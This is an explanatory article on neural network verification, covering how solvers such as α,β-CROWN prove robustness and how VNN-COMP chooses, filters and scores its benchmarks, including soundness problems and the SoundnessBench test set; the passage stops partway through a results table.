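# What neural network verification competitions show about naturally trained and certifiably trained networks

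## The verification problem and how solvers search for an answer

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region. A typical claim is that changing each pixel of an image by at most one grey level never changes the label a classifier gives it. Since 2020, teams have run their solvers on shared sets of problems in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In the main track of the latest contest, the winning solver proved or disproved the claim in 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or about 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

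Verification is intractable in theory, but in practice solvers settle nearly all of the 3,373 problems. This would show that the networks people ordinarily train are easy to verify if the problems were a fair sample of ordinary networks and ordinary questions about them, and if nobody had trained the networks with verification in mind. Checking either condition requires knowing what a solver computes and how it spends its time.

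### What a solver has to decide

A ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer takes the values h of the previous layer, forms the weighted sums z = Wh + b, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative sum with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early solver paper that much of the field builds on, calls a neuron active when its sum passes through unchanged and inactive when its output is zero. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a single linear function, and questions about it would be linear programs, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty comes from the kink in each ReLU at zero, where the neuron switches between inactive and active.

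The input region is the set of inputs that the claim covers, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The property is what the network's output must satisfy throughout that region. For image classifiers the standard property is robustness, which Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define roughly as follows. Take an image x whose correct class is t, and a perturbation radius ε. For every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate, the score of class t must stay above the score of every other class i:

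N(x′)_t > N(x′)_i

Subtracting one side from the other turns the task into a minimisation. For each wrong class i, the solver must determine whether the margin y = N(x′)_t − N(x′)_i has a positive minimum over the box.

Testing can't settle this because there are too many images to check. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and with ε = 1/255 each one can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same. That makes up to 3^3072 images around a single photograph, and the property also covers the values between levels.

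One such question, made up of a network, a property over a region, and a time limit, is an instance. It has three possible outcomes:

- Verified: the solver proved the property.
- Falsified: the solver found a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property.
- Undecided: the time ran out, or the solver gave up, with neither in hand.

The competition's tables list a verified property as "unsat" and a falsified one as "sat", because the solver's formal task is to satisfy the description of a counterexample. An attack is a fast search for counterexamples, usually by following gradients. It can falsify a property, but as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack proves nothing. An undecided instance also gives no information about whether the property holds. A complete verifier would decide every instance if it had unlimited time and exact arithmetic, but no solver has either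 in practice.

### Hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no algorithm can answer every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of a clause's three entries, q1, q2 and q3, is true and 0 when none is. The sum of these expressions over all the clauses equals the number of clauses only when the whole formula is true.

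The trouble is that network inputs are real numbers, so an input of 0.5 might cheat. The original proof added a small gadget that was supposed to reject such inputs, and it was wrong. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the gadget accepts every input between 0 and 1, and supplied a replacement that works. The theorem survived, and came out stronger. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, had already shown that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. Their construction for n variables fits on a line:

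y = Σ |x_i − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the three entries in clause j)

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every x_i is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only when every clause holds. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and a solver that proves y stays below n/2 has proved the formula unsatisfiable.

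How much does this imply about a network that somebody trained to recognise traffic signs? Very little, in either direction. The hard networks are formulas in disguise, with weights that a logician chose. Their input region is the entire unit cube, where a robustness question covers a tiny box around one image. The theorem is compatible with trained networks being nearly all easy, nearly all hard, or anything in between. (Such disguised formulas do turn up in the competition, as it happens: its SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 of them, half satisfiable and half not, with known answers that serve to catch bugs in solvers.)

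A second result in Sälzer and Lange's 2022 paper is more useful in practice. It shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed cap. Once a solver fixes each neuron as active or inactive, the remaining problem is a linear program, so the exponential part of the work comes entirely from choosing those states.

Katz and colleagues expected verification to be easier in practice than in theory, and their results partly confirmed this. They tested their solver, also called Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so a naive search would have 2^300 combinations to check, about 2 × 10^90. In practice, the solver often needed to fix only about 10% of the neurons to resolve the rest.

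But the effort varied a lot with the question. One property concerns an intruder straight ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, moving away on a fixed heading. The solver proved it for all 42 networks tested, using about 570 case distinctions per network. Another property covers any slow intruder beyond about 56,000 feet, from any direction. The solver proved it for 41 networks, using about 37,000 case distinctions on average, and timed out on four more. The two sets of networks are largely the same, so how easy a network is to verify also depends on the region and the property.

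### Bounding the output

A solver needs to consider two cases for a neuron only if the neuron can be active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Suppose the solver has shown that the neuron's sum z always lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it acts as a linear function within the region. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. Shrinking the region can make unstable neurons stable, but not the reverse.

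The fastest way to get l and u is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, IBP multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the products. The resulting limits are always valid but loose, because IBP treats the neurons in a layer as if they could all take their worst values at once, even when no single input produces those values.

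Linear bound propagation keeps track of more. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on [l, u]:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it lies −lu/(u − l) above it. For a stable neuron there is no gap. The solver then substitutes these lines backwards from the output until it has a bound that is linear in the input x, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is trivial to compute.

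A two-neuron example shows what each method loses. Let x range over [−1, 1], let h1 = h2 = ReLU(x), and let y = 0.3 + h2 − h1. The property to verify is y > 0. Since h1 and h2 are always equal, y is 0.3 everywhere, so the property holds.

IBP puts both h1 and h2 in [0, 1], and the worst combination gives y ≥ 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7. No proof. With l = −1 and u = 1, the linear relaxation gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≥ αx, hence

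y ≥ 0.3 + αx − (x + 1)/2

The bound depends on the slope α. With α = 0 or α = 1, the minimum is −0.7, the same as with IBP. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.2, the best bound this relaxation can give. This still doesn't prove the property, because the relaxation allows h1 to be on its upper line while h2 is on its lower one.

A single split at x = 0 proves the property. On [−1, 0] both neurons are zero, so y = 0.3. On [0, 1] both equal x and the two terms cancel, so the linear bound is again exactly 0.3. If the original region had been [0.2, 1], both neurons would have been stable and the linear bound would have been exact without a split.

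| Input region | IBP lower bound on y | Best linear lower bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| [0, 1] | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| [0.2, 1] | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

IBP still fails on [0, 1], even though both neurons are stable there. It needs further cuts, down to pieces narrower than 0.3.

The difficulty of an instance depends on the margin as much as on the unstable neurons. If the constant is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the linear bound on [−1, 1] becomes 0.1 and the proof succeeds immediately, even though both neurons are as unstable as before. An instance is easy when the true margin exceeds the slack in the bounds, and the number of unstable neurons reflects only the slack.

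### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the solver splits the problem and tries again on the pieces. This method is called branch and bound, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that *Reluplex* is a case of it. For each piece, the solver computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the piece is verified. Otherwise, the solver takes the input with the lowest margin in the relaxation and runs it through the real network. If that input is a true violation, the whole search ends with a counterexample. If not, the solver picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0, and adds both to the queue.

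Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, using a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. The first bound is −2.1, which is a false alarm, so the solver splits the problem in half. Both halves also give false alarms, so it splits each again. Two of the four quarters are verified with a bound of 0.4, one gives a false alarm at −0.3, and one has a bound of −1.4 and contains a real counterexample. The search stops when it finds the counterexample, leaving the quarter at −0.3 unresolved.

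A solver can falsify a property by finding a counterexample in one piece, but to verify the property it must rule out counterexamples in every piece. Zhang and colleagues found that first visiting the pieces that looked most likely to contain a counterexample made their solver up to 80 times faster on problems built from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The method helped most when the property turned out to be false. The order can't help much with a true property because the solver must visit every piece anyway.

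Each split settles at least one neuron, so with K unstable neurons the search tree has at most 2^K leaves. The method is complete because the tree is finite and the bound can be exact at each leaf, where the network is linear. But the search can be infeasible, since 20 unstable neurons allow about a million leaves and 60 allow about 10^18. Real searches usually close most branches much earlier. In the example above, K is 2, but two leaves are enough because a single split settles both neurons.

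It's easy to build a case where no branch closes early, though. One such network combines m copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own input, and adds up the differences: y = 0.3 + Σ (h2 − h1). The output is still 0.3 everywhere, but the linear bound is off by 0.5 for every copy not yet split. No branch closes until the solver has split all m copies, so the tree has 2^m leaves. With 40 copies that is about a trillion leaves, so how hard a problem is for a solver depends partly on the solver's bounds.

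Splitting is slow even at small scale. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple ACAS Xu questions to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. It answered three within about a second and ran into the four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, the five that timed out were the ones where it could not avoid splitting into cases.

A solver can also split the input region instead of the neurons, by dividing one coordinate's range in two. An input split tightens the bounds of every neuron that depends on that coordinate, and it also works for networks with smooth activation functions. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates split. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same to a 3,072-coordinate image gives 2^3072. With many inputs, one input split hardly changes the bounds, whereas a neuron split directly targets a loose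 part of the relaxation, however many inputs the network has. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it splits inputs for smaller networks and problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA, another entrant, splits both at once.

### The leading solver

The strongest solver in this line is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which took first place in 2021, 2022 and 2026. It starts with an attack, because finding a counterexample quickly makes further work unnecessary. If the attack fails, it computes bounds with CROWN, the basic linear bound propagation method. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the solver tunes by gradient ascent. This tuning raised the bound in the example from −0.7 to −0.2. If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the solver splits the problem into cases. The β refers to the technique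 that includes each split's constraint in the bound computation, which lets everything run in large batches on a graphics processor.

Finally, it adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every real input satisfies but the relaxation violates. They often link several neurons. In the example, adding the inequality h2 ≥ h1 raises the bound to 0.3 without any split, and adding one such inequality per copy would also avoid the trillion-leaf tree. Useful cuts are much harder to find in a real network.

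The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how much the later stages contribute, because one entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately stops after the attack and the bounds. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 falsified instances against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 verified ones against 1,982. Simple attacks therefore find most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs came from heavier methods. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because SuperSimple had results on only 17 benchmarks (sets of related instances) against 24 for the winner, and some benchmark proposers had already removed instances that plain CROWN could prove. Even so, the bounds alone proved so few of the properties that the 94% looks less like a sign of easy networks.

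### Three ways to train a network

How a network is trained affects how loose the bounds are. Natural training is ordinary gradient training on the task loss, with no adversarial or verification term. Adversarial training attacks each training example and trains on the resulting perturbed input. This improves robustness but doesn't optimise for provability, so a solver may still struggle to prove that a robust network is robust. Certified training also minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, often computed with IBP.

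For a given network and example, the natural loss is normally at most the loss under attack, which is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the provable bound. Adversarial training reduces the loss under attack, a lower bound on the worst case, while certified training reduces the provable upper bound. Only certified training encourages the tight bounds that a solver needs. A proof about a certifiably trained network is therefore good evidence that certified training works, but only weak evidence about natural training. Readers need to know which of the three methods produced the networks before they can draw conclusions about ordinary networks from a high share of decided instances.

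## How the competition chooses and scores its instances

Volunteers propose VNN-COMP's instances, and many of these volunteers also enter solvers. The instances are not a random sample of the networks people use, so what we can infer about ordinary networks from the 94% depends on which instances the proposers included and discarded. It also depends on how the organisers count the answers.

### From proposal to score

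Each proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a time limit for every instance. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 rules cap the sum of the time limits within one benchmark at six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes. Two of the 24 benchmarks in the main track exceeded the cap, one with 15 hours and the other with 11.5. Most proposers prefer many short instances. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 instances on sentence classifiers, each with a limit of 20 seconds. ACAS Xu has a limit of 116 seconds per instance, although some of its instances originally took days to solve. A solver that runs out of time after 100 seconds might have finished within an hour, so the short limits lower the share of instances that are decided by an unknown amount.

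Teams that enter solvers also propose many of the benchmarks. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators, and those seven contain 1,006 of the 3,373 instances. Together, everyone who entered a solver that year proposed at least 13 benchmarks and 1,465 instances, or 43% of all instances. The organisers encourage this overlap. In their review of the first three contests, Brix and colleagues ask developers of specialised tools to submit a benchmark that shows what their tool does well.

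The teams also have time to prepare. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the final solver scripts, though the solvers came in around mid-July. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams in the previous contest fixed their settings before the organisers released the final test sets. Teams therefore couldn't tune a solver to individual instances, but they could still tune it to a benchmark. The developers of NNV, a solver from Vanderbilt University, say they tailor their approach to each benchmark. An engineer who runs a solver on a new network without such preparation should expect a lower success rate than in the competition.

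Solver teams vote on the submitted benchmarks. A benchmark enters the main track, which the rules call the regular track, if at least half the teams vote for it. A single vote is enough for the extended track, which has its own ranking. This step seems the most open to abuse, because teams vote on the benchmarks they will be scored on and gain nothing from one their solver can't handle. But in 2026 the vote didn't keep hard problems out of the headline figure, α,β-CROWN's overall share of instances decided. The solver decided all 245 instances in the extended track, so including them would raise its share from 93.8% to 94.2%. Four of the six benchmarks in that track came only in a new file format, which probably lost them votes.

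A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it's a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and an undecided instance earns nothing. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best solver gets 100 and each other solver gets its points as a percentage of the best solver's, with a minimum of zero. Penalties can outweigh a large number of correct answers. NeuralSAT, a solver from George Mason University, answered 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly but scored zero, because 86 wrong answers or missing counterexamples brought its total to −3,270.

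Since the scale is relative, a solver can score 100 without deciding every instance. α,β-CROWN did so on a traffic-sign benchmark, where it decided 36 of the 45 instances. The rescaling also gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as safeNLP. The decided share instead weights benchmarks by their number of instances, so safeNLP alone accounts for 32% of the weight. This makes little difference for α,β-CROWN, whose decided share is 94% over all instances, 91% without safeNLP, and 93% if every benchmark counts equally.

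Results from different years are harder to compare because the scoring and the benchmarks have changed. The penalty for a wrong answer rose after 2022. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest with two tracks and no bonus for speed. The regular track then grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Six of the eight benchmarks in the 2024 extended track have since moved into the regular track, one of them in altered form. A change in the share of instances decided may therefore come from better solvers or from a different mix of instances.

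The test for a counterexample has changed as well. Earlier contests allowed a small numerical tolerance when checking whether an input lay in the region and broke the property, so one solver could prove the original property while another refuted the slightly relaxed version. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers also found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the teams that the organisers would therefore publish results both with and without a tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place. In 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the region. If the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the solver still earns its 10 points, but solvers that claimed a proof can also score and aren't penalised.

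### What the proposers leave out

In the same review, Brix and colleagues advise against benchmarks so hard that no entrant solves any instance, or so easy that every entrant solves them all. This helps the contest tell good solvers from bad ones, but it also selects instances by their difficulty, which is what a reader of the results would like to estimate. If most naturally trained networks were trivial to verify, or if most were too hard for any entrant to verify, a benchmark made of them wouldn't distinguish between entrants, and proposers would have good reason to leave it out.

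Some of the selection happens when teams build the networks, before they choose any inputs. The α,β-CROWN team wanted a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and relate each patch to the others. Because transformers are hard to verify, the team built shallow, narrow ones with two or three layers. For an object detection benchmark, it took a known detector, YOLOv2, and replaced the main part with a much smaller network. The NN4Sys team, whose benchmark covers networks used inside databases and video streaming, replaced a tree of several networks with a single one that solvers could read. Each benchmark represents a kind of system that people use, but its network is simplified, so selection at this stage favours easier instances.

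Proposers also choose the size of the region to verify. For a 2024 benchmark on flight controllers, the α,β-CROWN team wrote that it had set the region size "for a suitable difficulty given the timeout". MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor object recognition, uses camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Bounds tighten as the region shrinks, so almost any network becomes easy to verify if the region is small enough. A high share of decided instances on a benchmark with small regions is therefore partly due to the region size.

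Some proposers filter candidate instances by running a method on them and using the outcome to decide which ones to keep. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks contain convolutional networks that sort small photographs into 100 and 200 classes, respectively. The α,β-CROWN team picked test images at random, but removed those that plain CROWN could verify, "to make the benchmark more challenging". Because this removes easy proofs, solvers verify a smaller share of instances than they would on unfiltered images, and the networks look harder to verify than they are. The team kept some falsifiable instances, around 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to help expose solvers that claim false proofs.

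An earlier decision about CIFAR-100 probably had the opposite effect. The 2022 version had four networks, and the current one keeps two of medium size. The proposers say this reduced complexity, and if they dropped the hardest network, the share of instances decided went up as a result.

For the vision transformer benchmark (ViT), the α,β-CROWN team used CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation radius of 1/255. It dropped images if an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts succeeded or if a CROWN-like method could easily verify them. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of two networks. Because this filtering removes easy proofs and easy counterexamples, solvers should decide a much smaller share of these instances than they would of the full test set.

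The ml4acopf benchmark comes from power engineering. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid under a given load, and the properties limit how far a prediction may violate the grid's physical constraints. The proposers adjusted the size of the perturbation and the permitted violation until a simple gradient attack no longer found a counterexample, whereas the ViT team discarded instances with easy counterexamples. The adjustment makes more of the properties true, so solvers can hope to verify a larger share. It is less clear whether the proofs also become easier. A smaller perturbation tightens the bounds, but if the proposers stopped as soon as the attack failed, many of the remaining margins will be small.

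Two other benchmarks in the 2026 track were designed with difficulty in mind. One samples questions about certifiably trained networks according to how long α,β-CROWN took on them. The other, Relusplitter, takes instances from earlier contests and rewrites their networks so that stable neurons become unstable without changing the function the network computes. Its proposers built it because they found many existing instances too easy or too hard to be useful. Neither benchmark was meant to show how common hard instances are.

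### The same solver with four different success rates

An invented example shows how much these filters can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 robustness questions about a network. A simple attack falsifies 600 of them, and simple bounds verify another 300. A strong solver verifies 60 of the remaining 100 and runs out of time on the other 40. The table gives the results under each kind of filter.

| Instances kept (invented numbers) | Number | Decided | Verified |
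|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 96% | 36% |
| Easy proofs removed | 700 | 94% | 9% |
| Easy counterexamples removed | 400 | 90% | 90% |
| Both removed | 100 | 60% | 60% |

The network, the solver and the 40 undecided questions are the same in every row. The solver fails on 4% of questions about this network, but a reader who saw only the filtered benchmark of 100 would conclude that it fails on 40%. The solver proved robustness for 36% of the inputs, and most of the others have known counterexamples, so a reader who saw only the 96% might wrongly conclude that the network is nearly always provably safe.

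That second mistake is easy to make with the real figures too. The 94% for α,β-CROWN is the sum of the 59% of instances it verified and the 35% it falsified, out of 3,373 in the 2026 regular track. More than half of its counterexamples came from the safeNLP benchmark.

Nobody can reverse the calculation for the real benchmarks because the 2026 report's descriptions of CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT don't include the number of instances each filter removed.

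### The filters' trace in a simple baseline

The 2026 contest allows an indirect check because one entrant, SuperSimple, stops after the attack and the bounds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who also helped organise the contest, built it partly to measure how well simple methods do. SuperSimple decided 1,551 of the 3,373 instances (46%), but 823 of those came from safeNLP. It decided 32% of the instances in the other benchmarks.

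Its methods closely resemble the ones that proposers use as filters. If a filter has removed the easy proofs from a benchmark, SuperSimple should verify very little there, even where a stronger solver does well. The results by benchmark fit this closely:

| Benchmark | Instances | Verified by SuperSimple | Verified by α,β-CROWN | Falsified by SuperSimple | Falsified by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
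| CORA | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Dist Shift | 72 | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 17 | 62 | 0 | 6 |

The descriptions of the first three benchmarks don't mention a filter, and on these SuperSimple's bounds alone verified between 39% and 84% as many instances as α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, its bounds verified nothing, although its attack worked nearly as well as the winner's. The proposers of ml4acopf had tuned its instances against a simple attack. On that benchmark, SuperSimple's attack found none of the six counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but its bounds still verified 17 instances.

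The zeros may overstate the filter's effect a little. SuperSimple tunes the slopes of its lower lines, which plain CROWN doesn't, so it could have verified some instances that survived the filter. It also ran without a graphics processor, which the CIFAR-100 team had needed for its filtering because the networks are so large, so some of SuperSimple's failures may be timeouts. Either way, because of the filter, the 0 against 127 isn't evidence that simple bounds fail on networks of this kind.

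Kaulen also intends SuperSimple to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to keep. If the organisers retire those, the regular track will get harder even if people keep training the same kinds of networks.

### When nobody can contradict a proof

Removing counterexamples also affects how well the competition can check that verified instances are really verified. A solver is unsound if it reports a property as verified when the property is false. A programming error can cause this even when the underlying mathematics is correct. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance, so they rely on disagreement between solvers. If one solver claims a proof and another produces a valid counterexample, the first loses 150 points. If no solver produces a counterexample, the claim earns 10 points.

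Under these scoring rules, a solver that guesses "verified" gains points on average whenever the chance of a refutation is below 1 in 16. That chance is close to zero on a benchmark whose proposers have removed every instance that a strong attack can falsify. A solver that wrongly reports "verified" because of a bug benefits in the same way as one that guesses deliberately.

Some entrants openly report "verified" without a proof. SobolBox, from IIT Gandhinagar, samples inputs, searches for the extremes of the output, and reports a property as verified if the extremes it finds are safe. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them in 2026, and the organisers penalised it twice, both times on the same benchmark. On another benchmark, LinearizeNN, it got the full 100 points, as did eight other solvers. Nearly all of its guesses may have been right,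 but the results table lists them as verified, the same as proven results.

The most doubtful result of 2026 is on the ViT benchmark. ACT, a solver from the University of New South Wales, claimed to have verified all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, and Vibecheck, which finished second overall, had 111. None of the six solvers with results on this benchmark found a counterexample that would contradict ACT, so it received the full 100 points. Scores are scaled relative to the best solver, so ACT's claim also reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 61.5.

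All 200 properties may well be true, since each survived an attack with 1,000 restarts. ACT's claim to have proved them all is harder to believe, because it was well behind the leaders on other benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 it verified 35 instances against α,β-CROWN's 127, and it finished tenth of 13 overall, with ten penalties. However, its developers say that it compares sampled runs of the network with its computed bounds to catch errors that could lead to false proofs.

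*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2023 a solver called Marabou claimed to have verified 100% of the ViT instances in the same benchmark, when again nobody could falsify any of them. The claim later turned out to be unsound. The 2024 competition report by Brix and colleagues credits the α,β-CROWN team with the discovery and traces the fault to Gurobi, the optimiser Marabou used. Gurobi could report that no solution existed, meaning no counterexample, when one should have existed. The scoring couldn't detect the error, so it was found only because a rival team investigated. The extra 77 proofs shouldn't count as established until somebody checks them independently, though none of this shows that ACT is wrong. The 94% figure doesn't depend on those proofs because it comes from α,β-CROWN's results alone.

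### Planting counterexamples on purpose

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to close this gap. It includes instances designed to look robust to every attack while containing a counterexample that the designers know about. If a solver claims to have verified such an instance, the known counterexample shows that the claim is wrong, without the need for a second solver.

To plant a counterexample, the designers add a random perturbation within the permitted radius to an input and pick a wrong label for the result. They then train a network to give the planted point its wrong label, while using adversarial training to make the network robust to the other perturbations the attack tries. These two objectives conflict, so the designers had to adjust both. Attacks could find the planted point more easily if the wrong class won by a large margin, so the designers train for only a small margin.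 Training against a new attack also often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones, so each training step uses perturbations from several recent rounds.

After training, the designers discard planted counterexamples that a stronger attack finds or that the network classifies correctly. Half of the original inputs get no planted counterexample, so that developers can't score well by assuming that every instance is false. The published set has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three well-established solvers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Two of them were in the top four in 2026.

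The 2026 regular track included a smaller version with 60 instances. Vibecheck, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and NeuralSAT each reported 14 instances as verified. On the other 46, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13, PyRAT seven and CORA none. CORA left all 46 undecided, which is a good sign because it made no false claim when it couldn't find the answer. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and a score of zero. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed. The organisers penalise missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the nine penalties may not all be for unsound claims.

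This is reassuring about most of the leading solvers, at least for simple networks. It isn't evidence for or against the disputed ViT claim, because SoundnessBench isn't on the list of benchmarks ACT entered, and the 2026 version contains only two ReLU networks, one plain feedforward and one residual (with shortcuts between layers). The original set does include vision transformers, so a direct test is possible.

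A more general remedy would be for solvers to output a proof that a separate program can check, which could catch false claims without needing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind work only with a particular solver.

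## How the tested image networks were trained, and how many properties were decided

The 94% may not carry over to ordinary networks because of selection, and also because a team can train its networks to be verifiable. The best place to check the effect of training is the image benchmarks whose properties let every pixel vary at once, because solvers still fail there. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances of the 2026 regular track undecided, and 205 of them come from seven such benchmarks: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, YOLO, traffic signs, CORA, and a set of certifiably trained classifiers. It decided 79% of the instances in those seven benchmarks and all but four of the 2,416 instances in the other 17.

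A few of these 205 failures occurred because instances were chosen for their difficulty, but most did not. The proposer of the set of certifiably trained classifiers included 18 of its 60 instances because α,β-CROWN had already failed to decide them in 1,000 seconds.

### The early image benchmarks, 2020 to 2022

Several proposers trained networks with an adversarial loss and a certified loss added together, which the α,β-CROWN team calls mixed training. This is a form of certified training, since the loss includes a provable bound. It is labeled separately here from natural, adversarial and certified training because the balance between the two terms matters.

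The oldest benchmark in the group is mnist_fc, which first appeared in 2020. It has three small networks that classify handwritten digits, with two, four or six layers of 256 ReLUs each, and uses perturbation radii of 0.03 and 0.05. Its proposers don't state how they trained the networks. They may have used natural training, which would be the obvious default for a plain digit classifier.

The cifar2020 benchmark has three networks, trained in two ways. Two come from the 2020 contest and were trained with COLT, which combines adversarial training with provable bounds, so they belong in the mixed category. The third and largest was trained adversarially at a radius of 2/255.

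For oval21, the proposers say only that the three networks were trained to be robust to perturbations of 2/255. The work they cite for this training is also one they cite for provable bounds, so the method was almost certainly certified training. The two SRI ResNets have the same architecture, and both were trained adversarially, one against a weaker attack than the other.

Two sets of networks remain unlabelled. The first is the α,β-CROWN team's CIFAR-10 residual networks from the 2021 contest. When the team scaled up the design a year later, it gave training details only for the new networks. The second is from Carvana UNet, a 2022 benchmark that tests whether a network still finds the outline of a car. Its proposers give the architecture and the data but no training method.

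None of these proposers reports natural training. Some of the instances in the 2026 contest's Relusplitter benchmark are altered versions of instances from two of the early benchmarks, mnist_fc and oval21.

### Why the CIFAR-100 networks had mixed training

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks date from 2022. The α,β-CROWN team trained four residual networks on CIFAR-100 and one on TinyImageNet, all for a radius of 1/255. The loss had an adversarial term and a term from CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that combines IBP with linear bounds. The CROWN-IBP term had 95% of the weight for the two smaller CIFAR-100 networks and 99% for the other three networks.

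The team had also tried CROWN-IBP and adversarial training separately. CROWN-IBP alone produced networks with low accuracy that IBP could easily verify, which would have made for a poor contest. Adversarial training alone produced unverifiable networks. Mixing the two produced networks that IBP couldn't verify but a strong solver could. Under a strong solver, these networks also had higher verified accuracy (the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and a solver proves robust) than networks trained with CROWN-IBP alone.

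The team chose the training method partly because it produced networks that were suitably difficult for solvers. The options it reported did not include natural training. If adversarial training was too weak to make these networks verifiable, natural training would probably have done no better.

Readers of the latest results could easily miss all this. The description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce covers the architecture, time limits and filter, and refers back to 2022 for the rest. It mentions the training method only in a parenthetical note that the team used plain CROWN during training.

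### Results on five image benchmarks in 2026

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the five benchmarks that the rest of this comparison rests on.

| Benchmark | Training | Parameters | ε | Instances | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (2 networks) | Mixed, mostly certified | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 1/255 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (1 network) | Mixed, mostly certified | 3.6 million | 1/255 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
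| ViT (2 networks) | One adversarial, one mixed | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
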